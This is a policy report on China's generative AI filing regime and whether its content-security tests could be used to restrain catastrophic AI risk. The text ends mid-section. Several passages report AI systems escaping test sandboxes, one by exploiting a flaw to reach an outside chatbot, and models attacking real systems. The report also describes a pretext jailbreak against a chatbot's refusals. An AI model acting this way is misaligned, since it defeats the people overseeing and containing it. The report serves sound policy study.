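# Whether China's Content-Control AI Regulation Can Be Repurposed for Catastrophic-Risk Restraint

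## China's AI rules and what restraint of catastrophic risk would require

In China, a company must usually pass a security assessment and file its chatbot or image generator with the internet regulator before offering it to the general public. Officials wrote these rules mainly to control political content and protect social stability. AI systems have since become capable enough to worry governments for other reasons. Some can break into computer networks, and some may soon be able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

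Analysts disagree about what the Chinese system could do against catastrophic risks. Sceptics point out that officials designed it to check what a model says, that it covers only services open to the public, and that the agency in charge specialises in controlling online content. Others reply that a regulator which already examines models before launch has the hardest part in place, and needs only new tests and a decision from China's leaders. The answer matters outside China too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. Chinese companies also publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify.

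### Who makes the rules

No single law or ministry governs AI in China. The national legislature put an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. Meanwhile, regulators write narrow rules for one technology at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls this "small-incision" legislation. Seven bodies matter most for what follows.

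| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, and the filing and security assessment of algorithms and generative AI services |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | The technical standards behind the filing system |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy for AI in telecoms, manufacturing and digital infrastructure |
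| Ministry of Commerce | Technology exports, through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted items |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | AI research and innovation policy |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | Economic planning and support for AI infrastructure |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing of AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and cybercrime |

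China's national standards marked GB are mandatory and legally binding. Those marked GB/T are recommended and not binding, but regulators and companies both use them to judge whether a firm complies.

The CAC leads because concerns about content came first. In 2017 the Communist Party began to target ByteDance's news apps, where algorithms decided what each user saw, because it feared losing its power to set the public agenda. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces the first binding rules on algorithms to that conflict. The rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms. They required platforms to register, through a process called the algorithm filing, any algorithm with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilization. That criterion, the public-opinion trigger, still determines who must file.

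Rules on “deep synthesis”, the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023 and required providers to label such material and file in the same registry. The CAC and its partner ministries had issued the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon judged them inadequate. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required developers to keep training data and outputs “true and accurate”, which no chatbot can guarantee. Chinese scholars and companies, including Baidu, objected, and regulators softened the text.

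The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are still the main binding rules on public generative AI. They are also the legal basis for large-model filing, the stricter procedure in which authorities test a model before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with six other regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The state planner signed second, and the commerce ministry did not sign. In Chinese government the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence, and Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, read the planner's place as a sign that economic growth had become more important relative to control.

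Since 1 September 2025, further measures have required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, backed by a mandatory standard. Rules on ethics review followed in March 2026 and rules on companion chatbots in July 2026. The public-opinion trigger has remained throughout. The CAC's July 2026 draft revision of its general rules on internet information services would still require services with public-opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization to carry out a security assessment, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster.

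### What the content duties oblige a company to do

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services to uphold the “core socialist values”, twelve ideals that the Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. On its own, the phrase gives compliance officers little guidance. Singer and Sheehan similarly call the demand in the 2022 algorithm rules that platforms “actively transmit positive energy” too vague to enforce.

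The part with legal force comes right after it in the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*. Services must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The list also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an archived copy of an unofficial English translation, lacks the words “must not generate”, so English readers can easily miss that this is a prohibition.

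The Measures prohibit model output that undermines “social stability” but do not define the term. They are more specific about what follows a violation. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities. If a provider refuses to make corrections or commits a serious breach, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

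TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI gave companies something more definite to check against, naming more than 30 risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated them, describes some as familiar everywhere (algorithmic bias, leaked personal data, copyright infringement) and others as peculiar to China's censored internet, such as guidance on answering questions about the political system and Chinese history. The official aim is content security, which means keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of a system's output. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the official Q&A on the Measures, lists the problems that prompted the rules as false information, misuse of personal information, data security and discrimination. The list does not include what a model might enable an attacker to do.

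### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both “safety” and “security”. English speakers in AI policy tend to use “safety” for accidents and unintended behaviour and “security” for protection against hostile people. A Chinese official who says *anquan* can mean either of these, both, or content security.

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either “safety” or “security”, and translators render it differently. TC260 gave its *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024) the English title “Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service”. The national standard that followed has the same Chinese phrase in its title, which CSET's translation of the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology*, renders as “Basic Safety Requirements”. According to CSET's note on the earlier draft of the standard, that draft was mainly concerned with content that the Party finds objectionable,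 from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, though the word “Safety” may lead English readers to expect tests for dangerous behaviour.

The ambiguity of *anquan* makes official promises hard to interpret. In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for an AI *anquan* supervision system. Some observers took this as a commitment to work on the most advanced models, but Singer and Sheehan recount that months went by without clear signs of a government-linked institution for that work. The word's breadth also lets officials add new concerns without creating a new category. 郑 (2026) writes in the newspaper commentary *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework includes among its risks models that acquire resources without authority, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. TC260 published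 the earlier versions as non-binding guidance. Whether a Chinese rule addresses catastrophic risk therefore depends on the duties it imposes rather than on its use of the word *anquan*.

### Catastrophic risk and the four requirements

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, either because people misuse advanced AI or because it escapes human control. Ding and Anderson describe a small-scale case of misuse in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A catastrophic case would be hackers using a much stronger model to attack power grids or hospitals.

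Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Ding and Anderson give the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which broke out of a testing environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute. The model did not then try to breach other companies' websites, so this was a containment failure that fell far short of a catastrophe.

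Hu Naying works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In *AI越界警示* (2026), an article in the state news agency's daily paper 新华每日电讯, she writes that AI risk is spreading from harmful content to autonomous actions that a model's operators did not authorise. Her institute's tests found that some frontier models attacked real systems under certain conditions. She adds that such incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, and that some evaluations switch off the safeguards used in public products.

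Restraining harms like these requires four things: rules triggered by a model's capabilities, a test for dangerous capabilities, legal authority over the stages where harm can arise, and regulators willing to say no. If any one is missing, some dangerous model will get through, even if the others work well.

China's current rules trigger scrutiny of an AI service based on its effect on the public. They cover a mediocre chatbot with ten million users, but not a model that can find and exploit software flaws unaided if its developer keeps it in the laboratory. For catastrophic risk, the trigger would have to be a capability threshold, meaning a measured level of ability, size or training compute above which extra duties apply regardless of who uses the model.

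A content test samples a model's answers and counts the forbidden ones, while a test for dangerous capability sets the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and measures how far it gets. A model may refuse all harmful requests in a content test and still have the skill to carry them out, and if its weights are open, a hacker can run it on his own machine and change its settings. Hu Naying wants evaluators to check both what a model can do and whether it keeps within its limits, and to repeat the tests after major updates or when a model gains new tools.

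Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so the measures would not cover a model that escaped its sealed environment while in training at a Chinese laboratory. *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, relates OpenAI's account of such an escape on 20 September 2026. An agent had to find the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing, it found a flaw in the sealed environment and connected to an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 12 minutes, human reviewers became involved three minutes later, and the training run ended after two and a half hours.

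Willingness to say no is the hardest of the four to judge from a legal text. The CAC and its partners can already suspend a service, but officials who use that power against a small firm with a careless chatbot may not use it against the country's best model. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese policy since 2017 has cycled between tighter control when leaders feel technologically strong and looser rules when they feel behind. They cite the title of legal scholar Zhang Linghan's analysis of the 2023 rules, “Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.” On that view, holding back a strong Chinese model could itself count as a loss of *anquan*.

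Other writers list much the same requirements for such a system but leave out refusal. Prabhakar and colleagues score national policies on whether they govern serious risks, whether institutions can carry them out, and whether they cover the whole life of a system. They state that their scores do not estimate enforcement success. Hu Naying proposes management based on capability and potential harm, independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and responsibility from research through operation. Her process ends with correction and retesting, and she makes no provision for a model that fails again.

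### What counts as repurposing

Repurposing means applying the same legal duties, agency and procedure to a new risk. It would be repurposing if TC260 added tasks on cyberattack or biological weapons to the existing tests and the CAC refused to file a model that did too well on them. A new instrument run by another body is not repurposing, even when it addresses the same danger. The October 2026 draft export controls on advanced AI, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) attributes to the commerce and science ministries, are a new instrument of this kind. On present evidence, the legislation that the state planner said in November 2026 it was speeding up is another. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean broadcast report, describes the scope of that legislation as the whole process from development to use.

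Repurposing can be partial. If the CAC kept its filing procedure but replaced the public-opinion trigger with a capability threshold, the legal duty would fall on different companies for a different reason. That would take a change in the rules, whereas new test questions might need only a new standard.

Strict export licensing would not show that China's content regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can manage catastrophic risk. China could also have other means of restraint even if the CAC were unfit for the job. The CAC has reused its own tools before. It built the algorithm registry for recommendation algorithms and then used it for deep synthesis and generative AI, and Sheehan compares such tools to scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to construct. Each time, though, the CAC was applying the registry to a new technology, and the main worry was still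 what people see and read online.

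## How a generative AI service gets approved in China

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through two filings with the CAC. The algorithm filing is mostly an online form. The large-model filing takes longer, and officials log in to test the service before its release. The law mentions only the algorithm filing, so most of what outsiders know about the large-model filing comes from Chinese lawyers who have taken clients through it. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several of these lawyers between April and June 2024 and compared their accounts with official documents. The lawyers disagreed on some points but agreed that the procedure kept changing, so some steps may work differently today.

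### Who has to file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider of generative AI services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. On a plain reading, the provider assesses itself. Article 17 contains no test by officials and no grounds for rejecting a model.

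No regulation defines the public-opinion trigger. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. They report that in practice every public-facing AI service in China has to file, wherever its developer comes from. This includes chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read the trigger broadly and may apply it to some products meant only for business customers. One model can need more than one entry. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and website, and again as "technology support" for the products it sells to companies.

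For the assessment, the April 2023 draft of the Measures referred to a 2018 procedure for new technologies and applications, in which the police also take part. For a while, some lawyers called the new filing "security assessment 2.0". The final text refers only generally to state provisions, and the CAC now runs the new procedure alone.

### The algorithm filing

The 2022 rules give a provider ten working days after launching a service to file, so the filing was evidently meant as a record of services already running.

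The company first submits a business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. It then describes the algorithm. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found from screenshots in the CAC's user manual that companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset behind the algorithm, give its origin, and declare whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials receive the code itself. The company must also upload a security self-assessment. According to Pi and colleagues, the CAC now has self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm, including two for generative AI, with one for companies that serve the public directly and one for companies that supply other businesses.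 Finally, the company explains where users encounter the algorithm in its product, how many people use it each month and how it protects minors.

The public sees very little of this. The CAC released its first batch of thirty filings in August 2022, and most were a single page. Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, said it ranked trending searches by adding search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplying the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du remarked that anyone could have guessed that. They also doubted whether the CAC had the expertise to use the fuller filings, citing a report that ByteDance employees had resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to its officials. That was in 2022, before the CAC began testing language models.

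Lawyers describe the algorithm filing as a formality, and for many products it is the only step. Some local governments pay companies to complete it; Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

### The large-model filing

A generative product for the general public normally has to go through a procedure beyond the algorithm filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how this begins. Some said the company applies, while others said the CAC calls it in after the algorithm filing. The CAC does not itself use the name "large-model filing", and the only official hint of a separate procedure is that approved generative AI services appear on their own lists.

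The company submits five documents:

- a report on its own security assessment;
- the service agreement for the model;
- its annotation rules, meaning the instructions it gives to the people who label training examples;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- the set of questions with which it tested the model.

TC260 wrote the requirements that companies assess themselves against. Each company then sends its assessment report to the regulator, according to SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

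Next, the company sets up test accounts for its provincial cyberspace office. Officials use them to question the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had handed this work to outside agencies, though the lawyers could not name them. No public document lists the questions, but all the insiders expected content security to come first. If the testers dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and the testers question it again, which can take several rounds.

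It is unclear who gives the final approval. Some of the sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, and others said that these offices only forward the paperwork to the central CAC in Beijing. Bit Wise guesses that practice differs between provinces. Provincial offices announce approved services on their WeChat accounts as they go, and the central CAC periodically compiles the announcements into a national list. It had updated that list twice by late summer 2024.

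Pi and colleagues note that the in-person part of this procedure, including consultations and tests, has no explicit legal basis. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

### The 31 risks

The self-assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is only a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. The published text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists among its drafters several companies that have to pass the filing themselves, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

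The standard lists 31 risks in five categories.

| Category | Risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates the core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
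| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, privacy, reputation, personal information |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in areas such as medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

Four of the 31 risks are catch-all entries, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The total has stayed the same since TC260 circulated a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, before issuing its technical document of February 2024. The rules on keywords and refusals cover only the 17 risks in the first two categories, and the eight political risks require the most keywords.

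A few requirements cover security rather than what the model says to users. Companies must audit the code they build on, regularly check the model for hidden backdoors, and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. The stated purpose of that separation is to prevent data leaks and improper access.

### Checks on the training data

The first numerical limit applies before training begins. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, a company must sample it. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which the standard defines mainly by the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, the company must sample the data again and may not train on it if the sample exceeds the same limit.

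The company must then filter the remaining data. To check the filter, evaluators inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the total, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean. Companies that use foreign data must mix it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. Companies must also keep licences, contracts or collection records for the data they use.

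Annotators must take an exam before they start work. The company writes separate rules for examples that make the model more capable and examples that make it safer, and at least one reviewer must approve each safety example.

Outsiders question how strictly the data rules are applied. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that officials would struggle to enforce the requirements on traceable sources and intellectual property, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could train on non-compliant data and conceal it. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly proposed that regulators loosen their control of training data and put more of the limits on a model's output. In their English translation of the final text, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET's editors say it is unclear how enforceable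 the more stringent measures are, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies replace their models.

### What changed between 2024 and the final text

TC260 issued the requirements as a technical document in February 2024 and as a draft national standard in May 2024. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains the May draft. The draft's main figures, a bank of 2,000 test questions and a 95 percent refusal rate, reappear in the final text.

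The February document defined illegal and unhealthy information by reference to an older regulation on online content, which lists 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types, whereas the later versions refer to the standard's own list of risks. The February document also required any company that built on another firm's foundation model to use one that had been filed with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought a company could still pass if it retrained the foreign model enough. The draft dropped the requirement, and the final text only recommends that companies disclose which foundation model they use. The later versions also omit the February document's clause about frontier risks such as self-replication and weapons. According to CSET, the final text has much more detail on personal information and copyright than the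 draft.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a text chatbot that answers in Chinese and English and wants to prepare its filing.

The approval process starts with the keyword list, which needs at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, and the company decides how to use the remaining 7,500. It has to update the list every week.

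The company then writes three banks of questions. The general bank tests whether the chatbot's ordinary answers contain any of the 31 risks. The second bank holds questions that the chatbot should refuse. The third holds questions that it should answer, which cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The third bank prevents the company from passing by making the chatbot refuse every question about China.

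| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks | At least 900 of each 1,000 |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | At least 285 of 300 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | At most 15 of 300 |

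With 3,000 questions in all, the company meets the national minimum. It must update the banks every month.

The standard's 90 percent pass mark, which allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000, applies to the model's raw output, before keyword filters and other software remove anything. Users of the finished product should therefore see a lower rate of bad answers than the test measures.

The 90 percent mark and the 5 percent limit on data sources are in the main text of the standard, while the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked as reference material. In practice, provincial offices seem to treat all of these figures as minimums. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says the offices often demand higher scores. According to Bit Wise, NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate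 of at least 97 percent. At that rate, the chatbot in this example could wrongly answer at most nine of 300 questions, down from 15. NetEase has a commercial interest in making the filing sound hard, and its advice dates from the 2024 draft, but the advice fits what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of testing.

Because the refusal rate is an average, a chatbot can pass while failing completely on one subject. The smallest permitted question bank has 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks. If it had only 20 on incitement to separatism, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96 percent and pass. It would fail if the pass mark were 97 percent, and an official with a test account would probably notice the problem anyway. A regulator who cared about a single dangerous ability would need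 a separate pass mark for it.

The company runs all these tests itself. It may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that essentially nobody did. The tests consist of questions and answers, and the standard does not require anyone to try to trick the model into breaking its rules. A company must meet the standard to get approval, but meeting it is not enough, because the standard does not require such attempts and officials also run their own tests.

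### After launch and after an update

A service remains under supervision after approval. The company must screen what users type and publish a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal material. It must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service, and they have to keep up with national policy. If the model runs on a user's device, the company must build in a module that checks output against a keyword list and keeps logs. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC stays in touch with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

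Pi and colleagues write that a company that changes anything in its filing has ten working days to report the change. If it closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing.

The rules for a new version of the model are looser. The standard requires the company to repeat its own security assessment after an "important" update or upgrade, but it does not define "important" or require officials to test the model again. Inspectors checking compliance look for a record that the company did the assessment. A developer that releases several versions a year therefore decides for itself, at least on paper, which of them need a new assessment.

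The algorithm register contains a suggestive case. DeepSeek had only two entries there in November 2025, and the first dates from June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. Those entries do not show whether officials tested the new model under the large-model filing. They do show that an entry can stay in place while the technology behind a service improves a great deal. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an opinion article for compliance officers, lists tighter control over retraining and added tools among the things that Beijing would still have to add if it wanted to govern the most capable models this way. (Mythos is an Anthropic model to which the US government restricted access in June 2026.)

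### How many services have filed

The two filings produce separate counts, which are easy to confuse because Chinese officials use the word *beian* (备案), "putting on record", for both.

| Date | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 30 (first batch) | Did not yet exist |
| May 2024 | | About 137 (estimate) |
| August 2024 | | 190 |
| April 2025 | | 346 |
| November 2025 | 5,822 | |

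The estimate for May 2024 comes from the Chinese technology news site 36kr, which counted 305 models in China and estimated that about 45 percent had completed the filing. The CAC's own figure in August was 190. Hogue-Spears gives 346 for April 2025, or about 20 new services a month since August.

Pi and colleagues counted the 5,822 algorithms from Word documents that the CAC posts online, because the register has no search function. The entries belong to 3,787 organisations, three quarters of which have only one. Tencent has the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. Generative AI services for the public make up 67 percent of the entries and generative AI for business customers another 20 percent, so about 5,000 entries concern generative AI. Seven months earlier, the large-model count was a few hundred. Many of the smaller products may run on a model that another company has already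 filed, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, officials appear to have tested only a fraction of the generative AI products on record.

The CAC lists the services that pass but does not publish refusals. Nobody outside the government knows how many companies have applied, how long they waited or what officials asked them to change. The 36kr estimate is a poor guide to the pass rate, because 60 of its 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

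### Registration or licence

Accounts differ on whether the CAC's filing process amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, reports lawyers' view that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before they launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the CAC's user manual, describes a process much closer to licensing, in which regulators withheld formal acceptance until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

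Whether approval is a licence or only a registration matters for catastrophic risk because a regulator that issues licences can keep a model from the public, not just learn that it exists.

The lawyers' evidence supports Sheehan on the large-model filing. Officials get access before launch, ask for changes and can delay the service until they are satisfied. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing much better, and part of the disagreement may arise because the two procedures share a name. A lighter procedure, *dengji* (登记), or registration, also exists, which Pi and colleagues describe as record-keeping without substantive approval in advance.

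Some facts support Zhang's view of a light touch. Companies write and mark their own tests. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so a prepared company with good connections to the regulator could evidently get through quickly. The CAC has also come under pressure to make the process easier. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies.

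The newer studies support Sheehan's view. Pi and colleagues classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval, in contrast to the British register, where government departments describe their own algorithms and nobody checks the descriptions. Companies in China cannot lawfully launch a service without a filing number, and some app stores ask for one before they list a product. But Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and register entries, and they say they could not observe how officials verify companies' submissions or whether officials have the capacity to do so. Hogue-Spears calls Article 17 a release gate and reads it as requiring a government assessment, which goes further than its wording. Neither study offers new testimony from companies, so the 2024 interviews are still the best evidence of how officials behave.

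For a public chatbot, the large-model filing works as a licence in practice, although the law calls it a filing. No published rule lists what the CAC's testers may ask, so they could presumably add questions about hacking or pathogens without new legislation, but they are also free not to. When the CAC keeps a company waiting, it publishes no decision showing whether the reason was a political answer or something else.

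The CAC may also narrow the procedure. One of the lawyers said in 2024 that the agency could not keep up with the number of filings and was considering sorting models by risk, so that only high-risk ones would go through the full tests. The CAC had already relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it could not handle the volume. Officials have not announced such a change for generative AI or said what would make a model high-risk.

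## The case that content rules cannot restrain dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials can hold back a public chatbot until its answers satisfy them. Sceptics doubt that this power restrains capabilities that could cause mass harm, because officials care most about political answers. On this view, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent might well pass if its answers about Taiwan were acceptable.

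### Who holds the sceptical view

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, comes closest to arguing outright that content rules cannot restrain dangerous capabilities. His *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes the belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. He finds that belief in the work of Sheehan and Singer and in a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville replies that any model legally launched in China must first pass the CAC's standards, and that these are "worlds away" from what Clark means by safety.

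Colville's best evidence is the sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the national standard helped to write. To answer correctly, a model has to accept that advocacy of human rights can threaten state power and that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism. He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and only described the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's named some and also praised official programmes.

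Colville's argument is about what Chinese officials mean by "safety". He does not discuss tests for hacking or weapons, or claim that the CAC could never add them.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang objects that the rules are too lenient. She thinks they have "little protective value" for the Chinese public and serve mainly to signal to industry that the state wants growth. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so in her view it has no strong commitment to regulating them strictly. She warns that the resulting delay could lead to "AI-induced accidents and even disasters". Her objection is compatible with Colville's objection to the aim of the rules, because a regulator can be strict about politics and lenient about everything else.

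Far more writers document the focus on content without drawing the sceptic's conclusion. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that the government's top priority is "to retain control of information". Bit Wise reaches much the same conclusion from the 2024 draft standard. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find that current measures mainly target harms from content and ordinary security problems, yet they want regulators to build on those measures. None of these writers is a sceptic about repurposing, and the full sceptical argument has to be assembled from people who each accept part of it.

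### A trigger that ignores ability

The argument starts with what makes a service subject to review. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box*, a comparison of AI rules in Europe, China and the United States, that Chinese risk classification depends mainly on "a system's capacity to shape political discourse". The introduction to the 2025 national standard, in CSET's translation, supports this claim.

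Suppose a company has filed a chatbot with regulators and then trains a successor model that is far better at finding flaws in software. The app, its users and its influence on public opinion stay the same, so the new skill does not change the company's legal duties. If the company judges the update "important", it has to repeat its self-assessment, but that assessment would not reveal the skill.

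Levy and Perl note that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute is a crude measure of capability, but it tends to rise as models become more capable.

Sceptics can overstate this point. Many of the Chinese companies that build strong models also run public chatbots, so the public-opinion trigger already brings many of the worrying models before a regulator. Models kept for research or internal use are exempt, which is a separate gap. But the trigger does not subject stronger models to closer review. The Asia Society paper observes that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for risks other than political content. For example, the Interim Measures prohibit algorithmic discrimination but let providers audit themselves.

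### What an answer shows about an ability

A content test and a test for dangerous capability differ in almost every step.

A model passes the content tests in the filing if its rate of bad answers is low enough. On the questions it is supposed to refuse, every refusal counts as a success.

An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability tries to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. She sets a task with a checkable result, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and gives the model the tools a real attacker would have. She lets it try many times and rewrites the instructions when it gets stuck. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task, so she looks for a way around it, for instance by using a version of the model without its safeguards. She can conclude that the model lacks the ability only if she has tried hard to find it.

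Averages also understate the risk when an attacker needs only one success. A model that completes a break-in on 2 percent of its attempts would be harmless 98 percent of the time if scored like a content test. But an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again if it failed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

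Colville describes the standard's question bank as "red-teaming", which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. Bit Wise disagrees because the standard does not require anyone to try to trick the model. In its hypothetical example of such a trick, a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but when the user says he is studying foreign misinformation and asks for examples of the false stories, the chatbot recounts them. Bit Wise adds that tricks this simple do not work on Chinese chatbots on the market, partly because a refusal usually ends the conversation.

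On this point, Bit Wise's reading is closer to the text. The final standard mentions questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which is nearer to red-teaming, but only as one example of how a developer might make a model safer. The risky outputs are presumably those on the standard's own list of 31.

The content tests have a weakness even as tests of content control. Levy and Perl cite research in which small wording changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. At those rates, 15 to 60 answers would change in the minimum sample of 300 questions that a model should refuse, and the standard allows 15 failures. A model near the pass mark could therefore pass or fail depending on how the questions are worded.

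Levy and Perl make this criticism of benchmark-based approval everywhere, not only in China. They also say that no major framework states in numbers how much risk is acceptable, but this overlooks the pass marks in the Chinese standard, which allow bad answers at rates of 5 or 10 percent. For comparison, Levy and Perl cite aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per working hour. A 5 percent failure rate may be tolerable for insulting remarks about a province, but it is far too high for usable instructions on growing a pathogen.

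The thresholds in the standard show that regulators will set numerical limits. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues see more promise in them, as evidence of regulators' "willingness to impose capability-based AI safety standards". But the thresholds apply to a model's output, and a developer can meet all of them without finding out what its model can do.

### The clause that disappeared

The strongest documentary evidence for the sceptics is a single sentence that TC260 wrote in February 2024 and had dropped by May.

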